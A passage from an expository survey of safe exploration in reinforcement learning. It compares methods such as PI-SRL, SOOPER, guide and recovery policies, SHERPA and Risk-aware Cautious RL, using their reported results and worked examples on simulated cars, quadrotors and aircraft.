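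García and Fernández tested PI-SRL on four simulated tasks: parking a car, balancing a pole on a moving cart, hovering a helicopter in wind, and running a company against five programmed competitors in a business simulator called SIMBA. The table compares the noise levels that caused no failures with the level that earned the most reward. Actions have a different scale in each task, so the values of σ can't be compared between rows.

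| Task | Failure | Trials | σ with no failures | σ with highest reward | Failures at that σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car parking | Hitting a wall or the obstacle | 500 | 0 and 0.0009 | 0.09 | 78.8 on average |
| Pole balancing | Pole tilts over 12° or cart leaves track | 12,000 | Not stated | 0.00009 | 243 in the runs shown |
| Helicopter | Crash | 5,000 | 0 to 0.0009 | 0.009 | Low, shown only in a plot |
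| SIMBA | Bankruptcy | 100 | 0 to 9 | 90 | Low, shown only in a plot |

In the parking task, almost 16% of trials ended in a collision at the noise level with the highest reward. There were no collisions at σ = 0.0009, but the agent barely improved on the baseline. Raising σ to 0.9 caused many more collisions and lowered the reward. The helicopter results were similar. Over 5,000 flights, the total reward was about −180 million at the highest noise level without crashes, and about −76 million at the next level, which caused some crashes.

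An evolutionary method that won the helicopter event of a 2009 reinforcement learning competition scored slightly higher than PI-SRL, about −71 million, but crashed considerably more often. PI-SRL was thus a good way to reduce failures, although where it eliminated them, it also lost much of the improvement.

This is partly because the rule is based on the agent's current state, not the action it is about to take. A noisy action in a known state can put the car into the wall in a single step, before the baseline can act. In pole balancing, 126 of the 243 failures came in the first 4,000 trials, when some of the known states were close to the point where the pole falls. Later the known region shrank towards the upright position, and failures became rarer.

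García and Fernández also tested what happens when conditions change after the agent has copied the baseline. They tripled the standard deviation of the random error in the car's steering, from 0.1 to 0.3, and set the exploration noise σ to zero. The car now collided repeatedly, even though the agent was no longer exploring. With still larger steering errors, the car collided in every trial.

### Nearby states may not be equally safe

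One objection to PI-SRL is that distance from a familiar state is a poor measure of danger. A helicopter is probably safe one metre to the left of a familiar position but may hit the ground one metre below it, yet the formula assigns both positions the same distance. The formula can also overestimate risk. It assigns a risk of 1 to the far corner of an empty car park if the car has never driven there under the baseline policy.

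The threshold θ does not solve this, because it depends on how far the baseline moves in one step and not on where the hazards are. García and Fernández assumed that nearby states have similar best actions, and that similar actions in such states have similar effects. This is a smoothness assumption like the one in SafeMDP, and a pit with sheer sides violates both. They acknowledged that a badly chosen θ can make the agent mistake an unknown state for a known one, which can lead to damage. They tested only on tasks where others had already used this distance measure successfully, so their results provide little evidence about tasks where it fits badly.

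### Predicting what it will cost to continue

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As et al., 2026) uses predicted harm instead of distance. Its algorithm, SOOPER, works with a constrained Markov decision process in which d is the upper limit on an episode's expected cost. The agent learns to model its environment with several neural networks trained on the same data. Where the networks disagree, the agent has too little experience to predict what will happen.

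Before the agent carries out an action a in state s, SOOPER estimates the cost of taking that action once and following the prior policy from then on:

$$Q(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^{t}\big(c(s_t,a_t)+\lambda\,u(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big].$$

Here c is the cost of a step, u measures how uncertain the model is about that step, and γ is the discount factor. The weight λ sets how heavily uncertainty counts as cost. If λ is large enough and the model's error bars are right, the estimate Q is pessimistic, meaning it is at least as high as the true expected cost.

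Control passes to the prior policy as soon as the cost already incurred, plus the estimate for the proposed action, reaches the budget:

$$\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{k}c_k+\gamma^{t}Q(s_t,a_t)\;\ge\; d.$$

Suppose the budget is 10 and the robot has already incurred a cost of 4 (ignoring the discount). It proposes a shortcut, and the model predicts that taking it and then following the prior policy will cost 3 more. Uncertainty adds 2, which brings the total to 9, so the robot may go ahead. If the uncertainty added 4, the total would be 11, and the prior policy would act instead. Once more trips have reduced the uncertainty to 1, the robot may take the same shortcut. The test always leaves enough of the budget for the prior policy to finish the episode. Because it comes before the action, it also avoids the delay in PI-SRL's rule.

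The agent learns mostly inside the model, where a violation does no harm. A simulated episode ends as soon as the test would hand over control, and the agent receives a low estimate of the reward the prior policy would have earned from that point. It therefore learns to avoid the handover whenever it can safely earn more on its own. It also receives a bonus for visiting places where the model is uncertain. Data from those places reduce the uncertainty, which lowers the pessimistic estimates and allows more actions later.

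### The assumptions behind the guarantee

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, SOOPER keeps the expected cost within the budget in every training episode. They also prove a bound on regret over all of training, whereas comparable earlier work guaranteed only a good final policy.

The proof requires that random disturbances follow a normal distribution and add to the next state. It also requires smooth dynamics, with known limits on how abruptly the next state, the reward and the cost can change. The model's error bars must contain the true dynamics for every state and action. Finally, the prior policy must stay within the budget under all dynamics consistent with what the designer knows at the start.

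As with any limit on expected cost, a single episode can still exceed the budget. Wendl and colleagues leave limits on particular states to future work, along with agents that learn in one continuous run without resets, and both matter for fatal states.

After tests of SOOPER with disturbances that violate the assumption about noise, the SOOPER paper concludes that safety can be guaranteed for many kinds of noise "as long as" the prior policy satisfies the constraint. The proof gives no weaker guarantee for a prior policy that violates the constraint.

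If the prior policy is unsafe, the switching rule probably won't keep the agent within the budget. If the model correctly predicts that the prior policy will exceed the budget, every proposed action fails the test, so the prior policy takes control from the first step and exceeds the budget itself. If the model wrongly predicts that the prior policy is safe, the agent may go too far and then hand control to a policy that cannot keep the remaining cost low, and the test would give no warning.

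The experiments on this point used prior policies that were good enough. Wendl and colleagues trained three for a navigation task. These differed in caution and starting reward, but each was cautious enough for the mismatch it faced, and SOOPER stayed within the budget with all three. For the noise test, they trained the prior policies without disturbances, then added random errors of up to 0.25 to actions on a scale from −1 to 1. Costs again stayed within the budget.

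### How SOOPER performed

In their main comparison, Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER against two standard methods for constrained learning and SAILR, an earlier algorithm that also hands control to a safe policy. They trained prior policies in simulators with the wrong physics, such as a different pole length or motor strength, then continued training under the correct physics. The five tasks included walking, navigation and a simulated race car, with five runs per task. Only SOOPER stayed within the cost limit throughout training on all five tasks, and its final reward matched or beat that of every other method that also met the limit. The recorded costs are averages over 128 episodes, so individual episodes may have gone over the limit.

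Another experiment tested whether the prior policy helps the agent learn as well as keeping it safe. The task was to steer a robot to a goal past hazards. The researchers made the goal harder to find by halving its radius from 0.3 to 0.15. Agents that learned from scratch did not master the task within 200 episodes. An agent that started from a policy trained on the larger goal, but used a hand-written braking rule for safety, met the cost limit and learned more slowly than SOOPER. A prior policy that already heads for the goal keeps the robot safe and brings it closer to the goal, whereas braking only keeps it safe.

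SOOPER also worked with a prior policy trained only on recorded data (2 million steps from a navigation task). On a real race car, it roughly doubled the prior policy's reward while the average cost stayed within the limit.

### Training a guide without a task

All of this requires a safe policy, and one way to get one is to train it where violations do no harm. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023) did this in *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, before the agent's real task was known. In a simulator that issued costs but no task rewards, they trained a policy called the guide to move around as much as possible while keeping its costs below a limit. They rewarded it for the distance it covered at each step, because a guide that only varied its actions was safe but stayed in a small area.

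A second policy, the student, then learns the real task. The student starts every episode in control, but after the first step that incurs a cost, the guide takes over until the episode ends. The student also receives a bonus for acting as the guide would. This bonus grows when the student behaves unsafely, so training can focus more on the task as the student becomes safer.

The switch comes later than in SOOPER because it happens only after a violation. This makes sense if a violation is as minor as brushing against a vase and the limit allows several per episode. If the first violation is a fall into a pit, the guide takes over too late to help.

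Yang and colleagues tested the method on three navigation tasks in Safety Gym, with ten runs each. In the hardest, the robot had to avoid eight hazards and a vase whose positions changed every episode. The guide with this switching rule stayed below the cost limit throughout training in the target tasks. The only other method that did so relied on an expert already trained on the target task. Yang and colleagues reported average cost curves but did not count violations, so the results don't show how many unsafe contacts remained. There must have been some in any episode in which the guide took over.

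The comparisons also show why the guide has to remain available. An agent that started with a pretrained safe policy and kept learning exceeded the limit because the new reward changed its behaviour. A student that acted without the guide early in training also exceeded the limit. Gradually reducing the guide's share of control on a fixed schedule failed in two of the three tasks.

### Training a policy to recover

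Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025), in *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, chose tasks in which a single mistake ends the episode. Their agent learns to reach any position it is given as a goal, an approach called goal-conditioned reinforcement learning. In one task it moves a cart while balancing a pole, and in the other it flies a simulated drone inside a box. In both tasks, the agent fails if it does nothing.

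They first trained a safety policy in simulation, for 2 million steps on the cart and 2.5 million on the drone. It was trained only to return the system to a calm state, such as a nearly upright pole, from anywhere the simulator placed it. They then kept this policy fixed while a second policy learned to reach goals. Safety does not depend on the goal, so the same safety policy can be used for every goal.

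The agent decides when to switch by estimating, from the worst 10% of predicted outcomes, how many steps the safety policy would need to reach a calm state. On the cart, the safety policy takes over when this estimate exceeds 70 steps. It gives control back only when the estimate for the other policy's proposed action falls below 30. The gap between the two thresholds keeps the safety policy from giving control back too early.

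A form of the objection about nearby states applies here too. The number of steps to safety is finite just before the point of no return and infinite just after it. A neural network's output changes smoothly, so its estimate of that number can stay low just past that point. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues therefore added a second estimate, of how close the system will come to a failure limit on its way back, and made the safety policy take over whenever the margin is too small. On the cart, using this estimate in both training and switching gave the fewest mistakes. The method still assumes that states close to a safe one, and well away from the failure limits, are probably safe too.

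While learning to reach goals, the cart made at most 27 mistakes in each of 12 runs of 500,000 steps, and the drone made at most 7 in each of 9 runs of a million steps. Some runs had none. Episodes last up to 500 steps, so at most 2.7% of episodes in any cart run ended in a mistake. The cart reached about 70% of its goals, compared with 98% for an agent that ignored safety and made far more mistakes. Some goals were so close to the failure limits that the safety policy kept the cart away from them. Setting both thresholds to 30 eliminated mistakes in every run, but the cart then reached few of its goals.

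The number of mistakes depended heavily on how well the safety policy had been pretrained. One of the four safety policies for the cart led to no mistakes in three runs, while the worst led to more than 25. Every mistake in the cart runs happened after the safety policy had taken over, so the agent had detected the danger but switched too late. Just before a typical failure, the networks' estimates of the time to safety differed widely, which suggests that the safety policy had little practice in those states. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues proposed using this disagreement to trigger an earlier switch. SOOPER's uncertainty penalty works in much the same way, but it measures disagreement about what the environment will do next.

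When even one failure is unacceptable, the recovery policy is a better choice than Yang and colleagues' guide because it can act before the first violation. The guide is more useful when small violations are tolerable and the agent also needs help finding its way around. Both depend on a simulator that includes the dangers the agent will face in the target task. Yang and colleagues prove that a guide that is safe in the simulator will be safe in the target task, but only if its actions carry the same safety penalty in both. They warn that the guide may be useless otherwise. A policy trained in simulation therefore lacks the main advantage of the technician's route along the top row, which is that the route had already proved safe on the real floor.

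## What can an agent do with sensors that detect danger only nearby?

A robot entering a building for the first time may have no map, model of the floor or proven route, but it can still carry a sensor that measures how close the nearest hazard is. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) gave a simulated robot such a reading and trained it with two standard algorithms.

The robot has to reach a goal on a small island. Stepping into the water breaks it and ends the episode. It earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each step. At every step, it receives its Manhattan distance to the nearest water square, which is the number of moves up, down, left or right needed to get there. It is supposed to keep this distance above zero from its first step.

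At a reading of 2 or more, every move is safe. At 1, at least one neighbouring square is water, but the robot cannot tell which one because the reading gives no direction. It can still step back onto the square it came from, which it knows to be dry. If it starts at a reading of 2 or more and always steps back from a reading of 1, it will never get wet, even without a map. But it can never walk along the shore, so it cannot reach a goal there or cross a narrow strip of land.

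Neither algorithm in the test, A2C or Rainbow, contained a rule of this kind. Leike and colleagues trained each for a million steps with 20 random seeds and discarded the worst quarter of the runs. Both algorithms learned to reach the goal, but only after stepping into the water more than 100 times. Leike and colleagues explained that neither could handle a safety constraint, so the reading had no effect. The robot also observed every square of the grid, so it had the information it needed but no rule connecting what it observed to what it was allowed to do.

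### A warning without a map

*SHERPA* (Mannucci, van Kampen and colleagues, 2015) proposed such a rule for machines whose dynamics are only roughly known. The name stands for Safety Handling Exploration with Risk Perception Algorithm. *A novel approach with safety metrics for real-time exploration of uncertain environments* (Mannucci, van Kampen and colleagues, 2016) restated the framework and tested a new version of it.

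The framework has two functions of the state. The fatal function, F, is 1 in fatal states and 0 in all others. Fatal states include crashing, running out of battery and injuring a person. The agent does not know F, but it receives a warning function, W, which is 1 if there is danger within a known range of its current state and 0 otherwise. Mannucci and colleagues call this risk perception. The warning could come from a distance sensor, an alarm or a human expert.

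W gives less information than the reading on the island because it is only a yes or a no. A "no" is still useful, since it rules out fatal states everywhere within range. A "yes" means at least one fatal state is in range but doesn't show where. The agent can narrow down the location by combining the warning with earlier readings. For example, if it received no warning a moment ago, the danger must be in the part of the range that has just come into view.

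This reasoning works only if the dangers stay where they are, so Mannucci and colleagues assumed that F and W do not change over time. The assumption fails if a danger can move, as a person walking through the room does.

### Too fast to stop

Mannucci and colleagues tested their 2016 method on a simulated quadrotor drone in a square room 10 metres wide. The warning came on when the quadrotor was within 2.5 metres of any wall. This distance is its observation boundary, the limit within which it can distinguish safe states from unsafe ones. The controller chose a new action every half second and had to keep the speed at or below 1.2 metres per second. It was given only a range for the quadrotor's braking deceleration, 0.24 to 0.6 metres per second squared.

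They did not give stopping distances, but these follow from the standard formula v²/2a, where v is speed and a is deceleration. The last column adds the distance the quadrotor can cover in the half second before the controller next acts.

| Speed | Stopping distance at 0.6 m/s² | Stopping distance at 0.24 m/s² | At 0.24 m/s² with a half-second delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 m/s | 0.30 m | 0.75 m | 1.05 m |
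| 0.9 m/s | 0.68 m | 1.69 m | 2.14 m |
| 1.2 m/s | 1.20 m | 3.00 m | 3.60 m |

At 0.6 metres per second, the warning leaves plenty of room. At 1.2, a quadrotor with the weakest brakes needs 3.0 metres to stop but gets its warning at 2.5 metres at the earliest. An agent that relies on braking alone therefore has to keep its speed low enough to satisfy

$$v\,\tau+\frac{v^2}{2a}\le R,$$

where R is the sensing range and τ the delay. With the quadrotor's figures, the highest safe speed is about 0.98 metres per second. It is lower still if the quadrotor is speeding up when the warning comes, because the controller needs one step to level it and another to tilt it back.

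Suppose the quadrotor with the weakest brakes is 2.8 metres from a wall and flying straight at it at 1.2 metres per second. If braking were its only option, it would be in a lead-to-fatal state, meaning that it would already be certain to crash even though it has hit nothing and received no warning. Mannucci and colleagues adapted this idea from Fraichard and Asama's "inevitable collision states" for robots among obstacles.

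A sensor that detects fatal states cannot detect lead-to-fatal states, which are not fatal themselves but from which the agent can no longer avoid a fatal one. The sensor can measure a quadrotor's distance to a wall, but a quadrotor 2.8 metres from the wall is safe if it is moving at 0.6 metres per second. Whether its state is lead-to-fatal depends on its speed, its direction and how hard it can brake, as well as the distance, so the agent needs a model of its own motion to work that out.

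The real task is easier than this because the quadrotor can also turn. At top speed and the slowest turning rate the controller had to allow for, 45 degrees per second, it flies a circle with a radius of 1.53 metres. If it is heading straight for a wall when it starts to turn, it therefore comes 1.53 metres closer before it is flying parallel to the wall. The half-second delay increases this distance to 2.13 metres, which is still within sensing range. In a corner, however, turning away from one wall can take it towards the other.

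The shields described earlier find lead-to-fatal states by working backwards from a list of fatal states. An agent with only a local sensor has no such list, so SHERPA searches forwards for a way back to where the agent has already been.

### Searching for a way back

SHERPA's prior knowledge is a bounding model, which gives a range for each uncertain quantity. For the quadrotor, the uncertain quantities are the acceleration and the turning rate, which lies between 45 and 60 degrees per second. The controller uses these ranges to calculate a set of states that must contain the true next state. It then repeats the calculation for every state in the set to look another step ahead.

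The set grows with each step. After half a second of turning, the heading has changed by 22.5 to 30 degrees, a spread of 7.5 degrees. After two and a half seconds, it has changed by 112.5 to 150 degrees, a spread of 37.5 degrees. If the controller predicts far enough ahead, the set includes almost every location, so every action appears to risk a crash.

SHERPA therefore looks only a short way ahead. Before the agent acts, the algorithm predicts where the action could lead. From there, it searches for a backup, a short sequence of actions that would bring the agent close to a state it has visited before. According to *Safe Curriculum Learning for Linear Systems with Parametric Unknowns* (De Buysscher, Pollack and van Kampen, 2022), the whole path must also stay within states known to be safe. If the search finds no backup, the agent does not take the action.

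The island agent's backup is a single step back when its sensor reads 1. A flying machine needs longer backups because its state includes its speed and direction. A quadrotor that flies east through a point and later flies west through it is in a different state the second time, so the first safe pass is little evidence that the second will be safe.

Returning to an old state can show that the agent is out of danger. If the agent can get back to exactly the same state, and the same actions always have the same effects, it can repeat the round trip forever without entering a fatal state, so no state on that path can be lead-to-fatal. SHERPA requires only that the agent come close to an old state, which makes backups easier to find but weakens the argument. For example, a slightly higher speed at the same place could make a wall unavoidable.

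Before SHERPA, *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues, 2008) proposed a backup policy that leads a system from a critical state to a safe one. Mannucci and colleagues pointed out that this method needs a safety function known in advance and a single backup policy that works everywhere. SHERPA instead looks for a new backup at each step, so the designer does not have to supply a safe policy like those in the previous section.

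SHERPA kept a simplified simulated quadrotor out of dangerous states in *Safe Exploration Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning Controllers* (Mannucci, Van Kampen and colleagues, 2018). In *Reinforcement Learning based Algorithm with Safety Handling and Risk Perception* (2016), Shyamsundar, Mannucci and van Kampen tested whether an agent could also learn a task under these restrictions. They combined SHERPA with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the return of each action in each state. After 5,000 iterations, the agent had safely explored an unknown simulated environment, and its estimates were within 10% of the optimal values.

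Researchers have since used backups outside simulation. *Enabling Safety for Aerial Robots* (2025) describes gatekeeper, a method in which every path the robot considers ends in a backup path. According to the paper, gatekeeper has been demonstrated on a real quadrotor that navigated and explored unknown environments.

### Scoring instead of searching

Searching for a backup at every step takes a lot of computation. The 2016 version replaces the search with a score for each possible course of action. It divides the state space into boxes called tiles. For the quadrotor, Mannucci and colleagues split each horizontal coordinate, the speed and the heading into 20 intervals, and the pitch into three positions (forward, level and back), which makes 480,000 tiles. Before the flight, the algorithm uses the bounding model to calculate which tiles each action can lead to from each tile.

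Tiles make the calculation faster but less precise. A heading tile is 18 degrees wide, so a turn of 22.5 to 30 degrees covers between 1.25 and 1.67 tiles. The algorithm rounds this range outwards to between 1 and 2 tiles. After five steps, the total turn is between 5 and 10 tiles, or 90 to 180 degrees. Without the rounding, the range would be 112.5 to 150 degrees.

During the flight, the controller considers only commands that repeat one action for three to five steps. It predicts the set of tiles in which each command could end and scores that set. It carries out only the first step of the best command, then observes the result and repeats the process. Mannucci and colleagues tried two scoring methods, which they called the operative metric and the proximity metric.

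The operative metric uses the warning signal. It gives each tile one of four values:

| What the agent knows about the tile | Value |
|---|---|
| It has been there | 1 |
| It was within range when there was no warning | 0 |
| Nothing yet | −100 |
| It may contain a fatal state | −1,000,000 |

Without a warning, the agent counts every tile wholly within range as safe. With a warning, it counts every tile that is even partly within range and still unknown as possibly fatal. A command's score is the average value of the tiles where it could end. A command that could end in any of 100 tiles, one possibly fatal and the rest safe, scores −10,000. A command that could end only in unknown tiles scores −100, so it ranks higher. The four fixed values are a crude substitute for probabilities, which the next section discusses.

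The warning covers only fatal states, so a tile can count as safe and still be lead-to-fatal. The controller can avoid such a tile only if its short prediction reaches the danger beyond it.

The proximity metric uses distance from familiar states. It takes the centre c of the predicted set C, measures the distance to the nearest visited tile v, and subtracts a further amount for the spread of the set:

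$$\text{score}(C)=-\min_{v\ \text{visited}} d(c,v)\;-\;\eta\,\max_{v'\in C} d(c,v').$$

Mannucci and colleagues set η to 0.3 for the quadrotor. The distance d gives more weight to quantities that are hard to control. The quadrotor's weights were 5 for each coordinate, 2 for speed and 1 each for heading and pitch. The controller also has to reject or heavily penalise commands that could lead to a possibly fatal tile, because d does not include warnings.

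PI-SRL also used distance from familiar states, but only for the agent's current state. The proximity metric scores predicted states, so the controller can respond sooner.

### The quadrotor and the aircraft

Mannucci and colleagues compared the two metrics with random actions. The quadrotor started each run in the middle of the room, moving in a random direction at 0.4 to 0.6 metres per second. It completed the run if it flew for 300 steps (150 seconds) without hitting a wall or exceeding the speed limit.

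The other task was to control an aircraft's elevator, the movable surface on the tail that pitches the nose up or down. The aircraft flew at 300 feet per second and had to stay within 80 feet of its starting altitude for 600 steps, or 60 seconds. It also had to keep its angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, within limits that prevented a stall. The controller received a warning when the aircraft was within 30 feet of an altitude limit or within 6 degrees of a limit on the angle. It had an estimate of the elevator's effectiveness that was accurate to within 5%.

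| Task | Choice of actions | Runs completed | Shortest run | Mean run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor, 300 steps | Random | Not stated | Not stated | 19.3 steps |
| Quadrotor, 300 steps | Operative metric | 100% | 300 steps | 300 steps |
| Quadrotor, 300 steps | Proximity metric | 44% | 34 steps | 161 steps |
| Aircraft, 600 steps | Random | Not stated | Not stated | 60 steps |
| Aircraft, 600 steps | Operative metric | 15.7% | 58 steps | 154 steps |
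| Aircraft, 600 steps | Proximity metric | 22% | 129 steps | 350 steps |

The operative metric worked perfectly for the quadrotor but failed in more than four out of five runs for the aircraft. The main reason is how far ahead each prediction extended compared with how quickly the vehicle responded. Commands for the quadrotor lasted up to 2.5 seconds, and even at its slowest turning rate it could turn away from a wall in 2 seconds, so the controller could compare a command that hit the wall with one that avoided it. The quadrotor usually steered away, and it reversed when it was heading into a corner.

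Commands for the aircraft lasted at most half a second. The elevator changes how fast the nose pitches, which gradually changes the angle of attack, then the direction of flight, and finally the altitude. Little of this happens in half a second, so pulling up and doing nothing lead to almost the same predicted altitude.

An aircraft descending at 2 degrees loses about 10 feet per second, or 5 feet over the longest prediction. At 50 feet from the limit, all the predicted states still look safe, so the controller has no reason to correct the descent. As the aircraft gets closer, the longer commands become unsafe, then the shorter ones. In a typical run, no safe command remained after about 13.5 seconds. The controller then chose a random action, and the aircraft soon left the permitted range.

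The set of possible states keeps growing as the controller looks further ahead, and the loss of precision limits how much this helps. The controller therefore needs either a better model or a way to act before it predicts danger. The proximity metric lets it act earlier by penalising distance from familiar altitudes, even far from the limit. Altitude had the largest weight in the metric. In the best runs, the aircraft stayed within 1 degree of level flight and lasted the full minute. In others, it settled into a gentle descent and eventually reached the limit, because the metric also favoured continuing in a familiar direction.

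The same preference for the familiar gave poor results in the room. If the quadrotor happened to turn at the start, it kept turning forever. At its starting speed, it would fly a circle at most 1.5 metres across in a room 10 metres wide, which kept it safe but taught it nothing more about the room. If it did not turn at the start, the controller let it drift towards a wall and then tilted it back to slow it down. The quadrotor reversed in time at low speeds and went on flying back and forth, but it crashed at higher speeds.

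Completing a run is therefore weak evidence of exploration. The comparison is also limited because Mannucci and colleagues did not report how many runs they made, and because the controllers had no task to learn. The controllers always chose the action with the best safety score, whereas an agent that also seeks reward might propose riskier actions or have a reason to leave the circle.

Nunes (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, repeated both tasks with ProxOp, a combination of the two metrics. ProxOp was a compromise. It did better than one of the original metrics in the quadrotor task and better than the other in the aircraft task, but it did not beat both in either task. Nunes recommended it when the designer does not know in advance which metric will suit the machine.

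In 2018, Mannucci and colleagues presented OptiSHERPA, which uses safety metrics for systems too complex for SHERPA's backups. They reported that it could handle such systems safely and demonstrated it on a simulated aircraft altitude task. The 2016 results would not support so strong a claim, since both metrics failed in most of the aircraft runs.

### When the bounds are unknown or wrong

All these methods need bounds that contain the machine's true behaviour. Suppose the quadrotor actually decelerates at 0.2 metres per second squared, just below the assumed range of 0.24 to 0.6. At the speed of 0.98 metres per second calculated above, it needs 2.9 metres to react and stop. The sensor works correctly and warns at 2.5 metres, but braking alone would still end in a crash. Wider bounds would protect against such errors, but the predicted sets would grow faster and the agent would have to reject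 more actions.

Nunes tried to estimate the bounds from data. He used Gaussian processes, a statistical method that gives each prediction a margin of error, and represented the possible states as ellipsoids instead of as a separate range for each quantity. In the aircraft task, his method worked about as well as the original bounds for the proximity metric and for ProxOp, but considerably worse for the operative metric.

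De Buysscher and colleagues called the need for a bounding model a considerable drawback of SHERPA and similar algorithms. Their method estimates the model while the agent runs and passes the estimate to a filter that blocks unsafe actions. The designer has to specify only the number of states and actions. In simulation, the agent safely learned to control a mass on a spring and the altitude and orientation of a quadrotor. They restricted the method to linear systems, in which effects are proportional to their causes, and to systems whose parts move independently of each other. The layered dynamics of the aircraft would not meet the second condition.

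Too much caution can stall the learning of a model here too, as it did with the shield on the ice. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025) address this in *Safe Guaranteed Dynamics Exploration with Probabilistic Models* by combining caution about safety with optimism about what the agent can learn. The agent plans towards the states that would tell it most about its dynamics, but follows the plan only as far as it can be sure of staying safe. It may have to stop before reaching those states, but the data it collects on the way still reduce its uncertainty about the dynamics, so it can keep learning.

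## What changes when a prior model and local sensing are combined?

Mannucci and colleagues' controllers did not use probabilities, so a region that might contain a wall got the same score whether the chance of hitting the wall was one in two or one in a thousand. The shields described earlier used probabilities, but they needed a list of all unsafe states in advance. An agent needs neither that list nor exact probabilities if it combines a sensor with a rough model of its own movement. The sensor detects which nearby states are dangerous, and the model estimates how likely each action is to lead into one of them.

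This would help the robot on the island, whose only safe move at a reading of 1 was to step back. If the sensor also showed which neighbouring square was water, and if the robot had an estimate of how often it slips, the robot could calculate the risk of walking along the shore and decide whether to accept it.

### A restriction that loosens with experience

*Cautious Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints* (Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening, 2020) presents Cautious RL, a method that combines a prior model with local sensing. The agent can see which states are unsafe up to a fixed number of steps away. It starts with a model of its own movement, which may be wrong, and corrects it by counting where its actions lead. Before each move, it calculates the probability that each action will take it into an unsafe state within the next few steps. It discards any action for which this probability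 reaches a critical level.

On its first visit to a state, the agent may take only the safest action, and it looks ahead as far as its sensor reaches. On later visits it may choose from more actions, and it looks fewer steps ahead, eventually only one. Hasanbeig and colleagues compared this to a trainee helicopter pilot who first lifts just off the ground and lands at once, then stays up a little longer each time. But shortening the look-ahead is a doubtful way to relax the restriction, because a one-step prediction can miss a lead-to-fatal state even in a familiar place.

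The test used a grid of 20 by 20 squares, where a robot had to cross a narrow bridge between unsafe squares. The robot slipped to a random square in its neighbourhood on 15% of its moves, although its initial model contained no slips. It could see two steps ahead. In 500 training episodes it never entered an unsafe square, whereas an unrestricted learner did so in 36.48% of episodes. The restricted robot also learned the task in 170 episodes instead of 500.

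The critical level in this test was 0.82, which is less reckless than it seems because the calculation assumes that the agent will act as dangerously as possible after its next move. Even a step towards an unsafe square therefore gets a high score. Hasanbeig and colleagues acknowledged choosing 0.82 to be close to the floor's 85% reliability, and the viewing distance to suit the gap at the bridge. A designer could not tune these settings for an unknown floor, so the perfect record is weak evidence about such floors.

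They also tried *Pac-Man* with four ghosts and more than 80,000 states. The ghosts caught the restricted player in 10.77% of 20,000 training games and the unrestricted one in 52.69%. It is hard to know how much weight to give this comparison, because the paper also states that the unrestricted player needed 80,000 games to score its first win, which contradicts the 47.31% of games it supposedly won.

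### Beliefs in the form of counts

Cautious RL keeps a single estimate for each probability. A move that worked in its only try gets the same 100% estimate as one that worked in all of a thousand tries. An agent relying on this estimate alone may therefore prefer a barely tried action to a well-tested one that looks slightly riskier. Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023), in *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning*, added a measure of confidence and called the result Risk-aware Cautious RL (RCRL).

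In RCRL, the agent represents its belief about the outcome of each action in each state as a Dirichlet distribution. This is a probability distribution over sets of probabilities, and its parameters work like counts. Suppose a move can end in the intended square or, after a slip, in one of four others. The belief (12, 1, 1, 1, 1) treats the agent as if it had already seen 16 tries, of which 12 ended in the intended square and one in each of the others. The designer supplies these starting counts, which are the prior. Each time the agent takes the action, it adds 1 to the count of the outcome that occurred. If the next move goes as intended, the belief becomes (13, 1, 1, 1, 1).

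Write α_j for the count of outcome j and α₀ for the sum of all the counts. The mean and variance of the believed probability p_j are then

$$\bar p_j=\frac{\alpha_j}{\alpha_0},\qquad \operatorname{Var}(p_j)=\frac{\alpha_j(\alpha_0-\alpha_j)}{\alpha_0^2(\alpha_0+1)}.$$

The variance shrinks as the counts grow, so the agent is much surer of the belief (120, 10, 10, 10, 10) than of (12, 1, 1, 1, 1), even though their means are the same. The intervals that Hamel-De le Court and colleagues calculated for their robust shield also narrow with data, but they contain no information before sampling begins. A Dirichlet prior gives the agent a usable estimate before its first move, although the estimate's accuracy depends on the designer's guess.

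### The risk over several steps

The agent combines these beliefs with what it sees. It calculates risk over m steps, where m must not exceed its observation boundary. It works backwards, as a probabilistic shield does, but it uses its believed probabilities and counts only the states that it sees to be unsafe. Those states have a risk of 1 throughout. All others start at 0, and for them each further step gives

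$$\bar\rho^{\,n+1}(s,a)=\sum_{s'}\bar p(s'\mid s,a)\,\bar\rho^{\,n}(s'),\qquad \bar\rho^{\,n}(s)=\min_a\bar\rho^{\,n}(s,a).$$

As in the shield, the minimum assumes that the agent will act carefully after the current action. Cautious RL assumed the opposite, so the two methods need very different risk tolerances. Mitta and colleagues defended the new assumption by again comparing the agent to a pilot, who takes one small risk and then flies cautiously until the helicopter is clearly out of danger. The agent also has to assume some fixed behaviour before it can calculate risk, because the risk of an action depends on what the agent does next, which in turn depends on the risks it calculates.

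To estimate how uncertain the result is, RCRL treats the m-step risk as a function g of all the transition probabilities. It asks how much g would change if each probability were slightly different, and combines the answers with the agent's uncertainty about those probabilities:

$$\bar V(s,a)=\sum_{i,b}\sum_{j,k}\frac{\partial g}{\partial p_b^{ij}}\,\frac{\partial g}{\partial p_b^{ik}}\,\operatorname{Cov}\!\big(p_b^{ij},p_b^{ik}\big).$$

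p_b^{ij} is the believed probability that action b leads from state i to state j. The covariance measures how two of these probabilities vary together. If one outcome of a move is more likely than the agent thought, the others must be less likely. The formula is a first-order approximation that treats g as linear near the current estimate, so it is less reliable when the agent is very uncertain.

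Mitta and colleagues proved that the estimated risk converges to the true risk if the agent tries every reachable action in every reachable state infinitely often. The proof therefore guarantees nothing about the first steps, when the agent has the least information. It also assumes that the agent keeps trying every action, but the restriction is meant to stop the agent from trying some of them.

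### How confident the agent has to be

Cantelli's inequality turns the mean and variance into a limit. For any quantity X, and any positive λ, the probability that X is at most its mean plus λ is at least 1 − Var(X)/(Var(X) + λ²). If we set this expression equal to a required confidence C and solve for λ, we get

$$\Phi=\bar\rho^{\,m}(s,a)+\sqrt{\frac{\bar V(s,a)\,C}{1-C}}.$$

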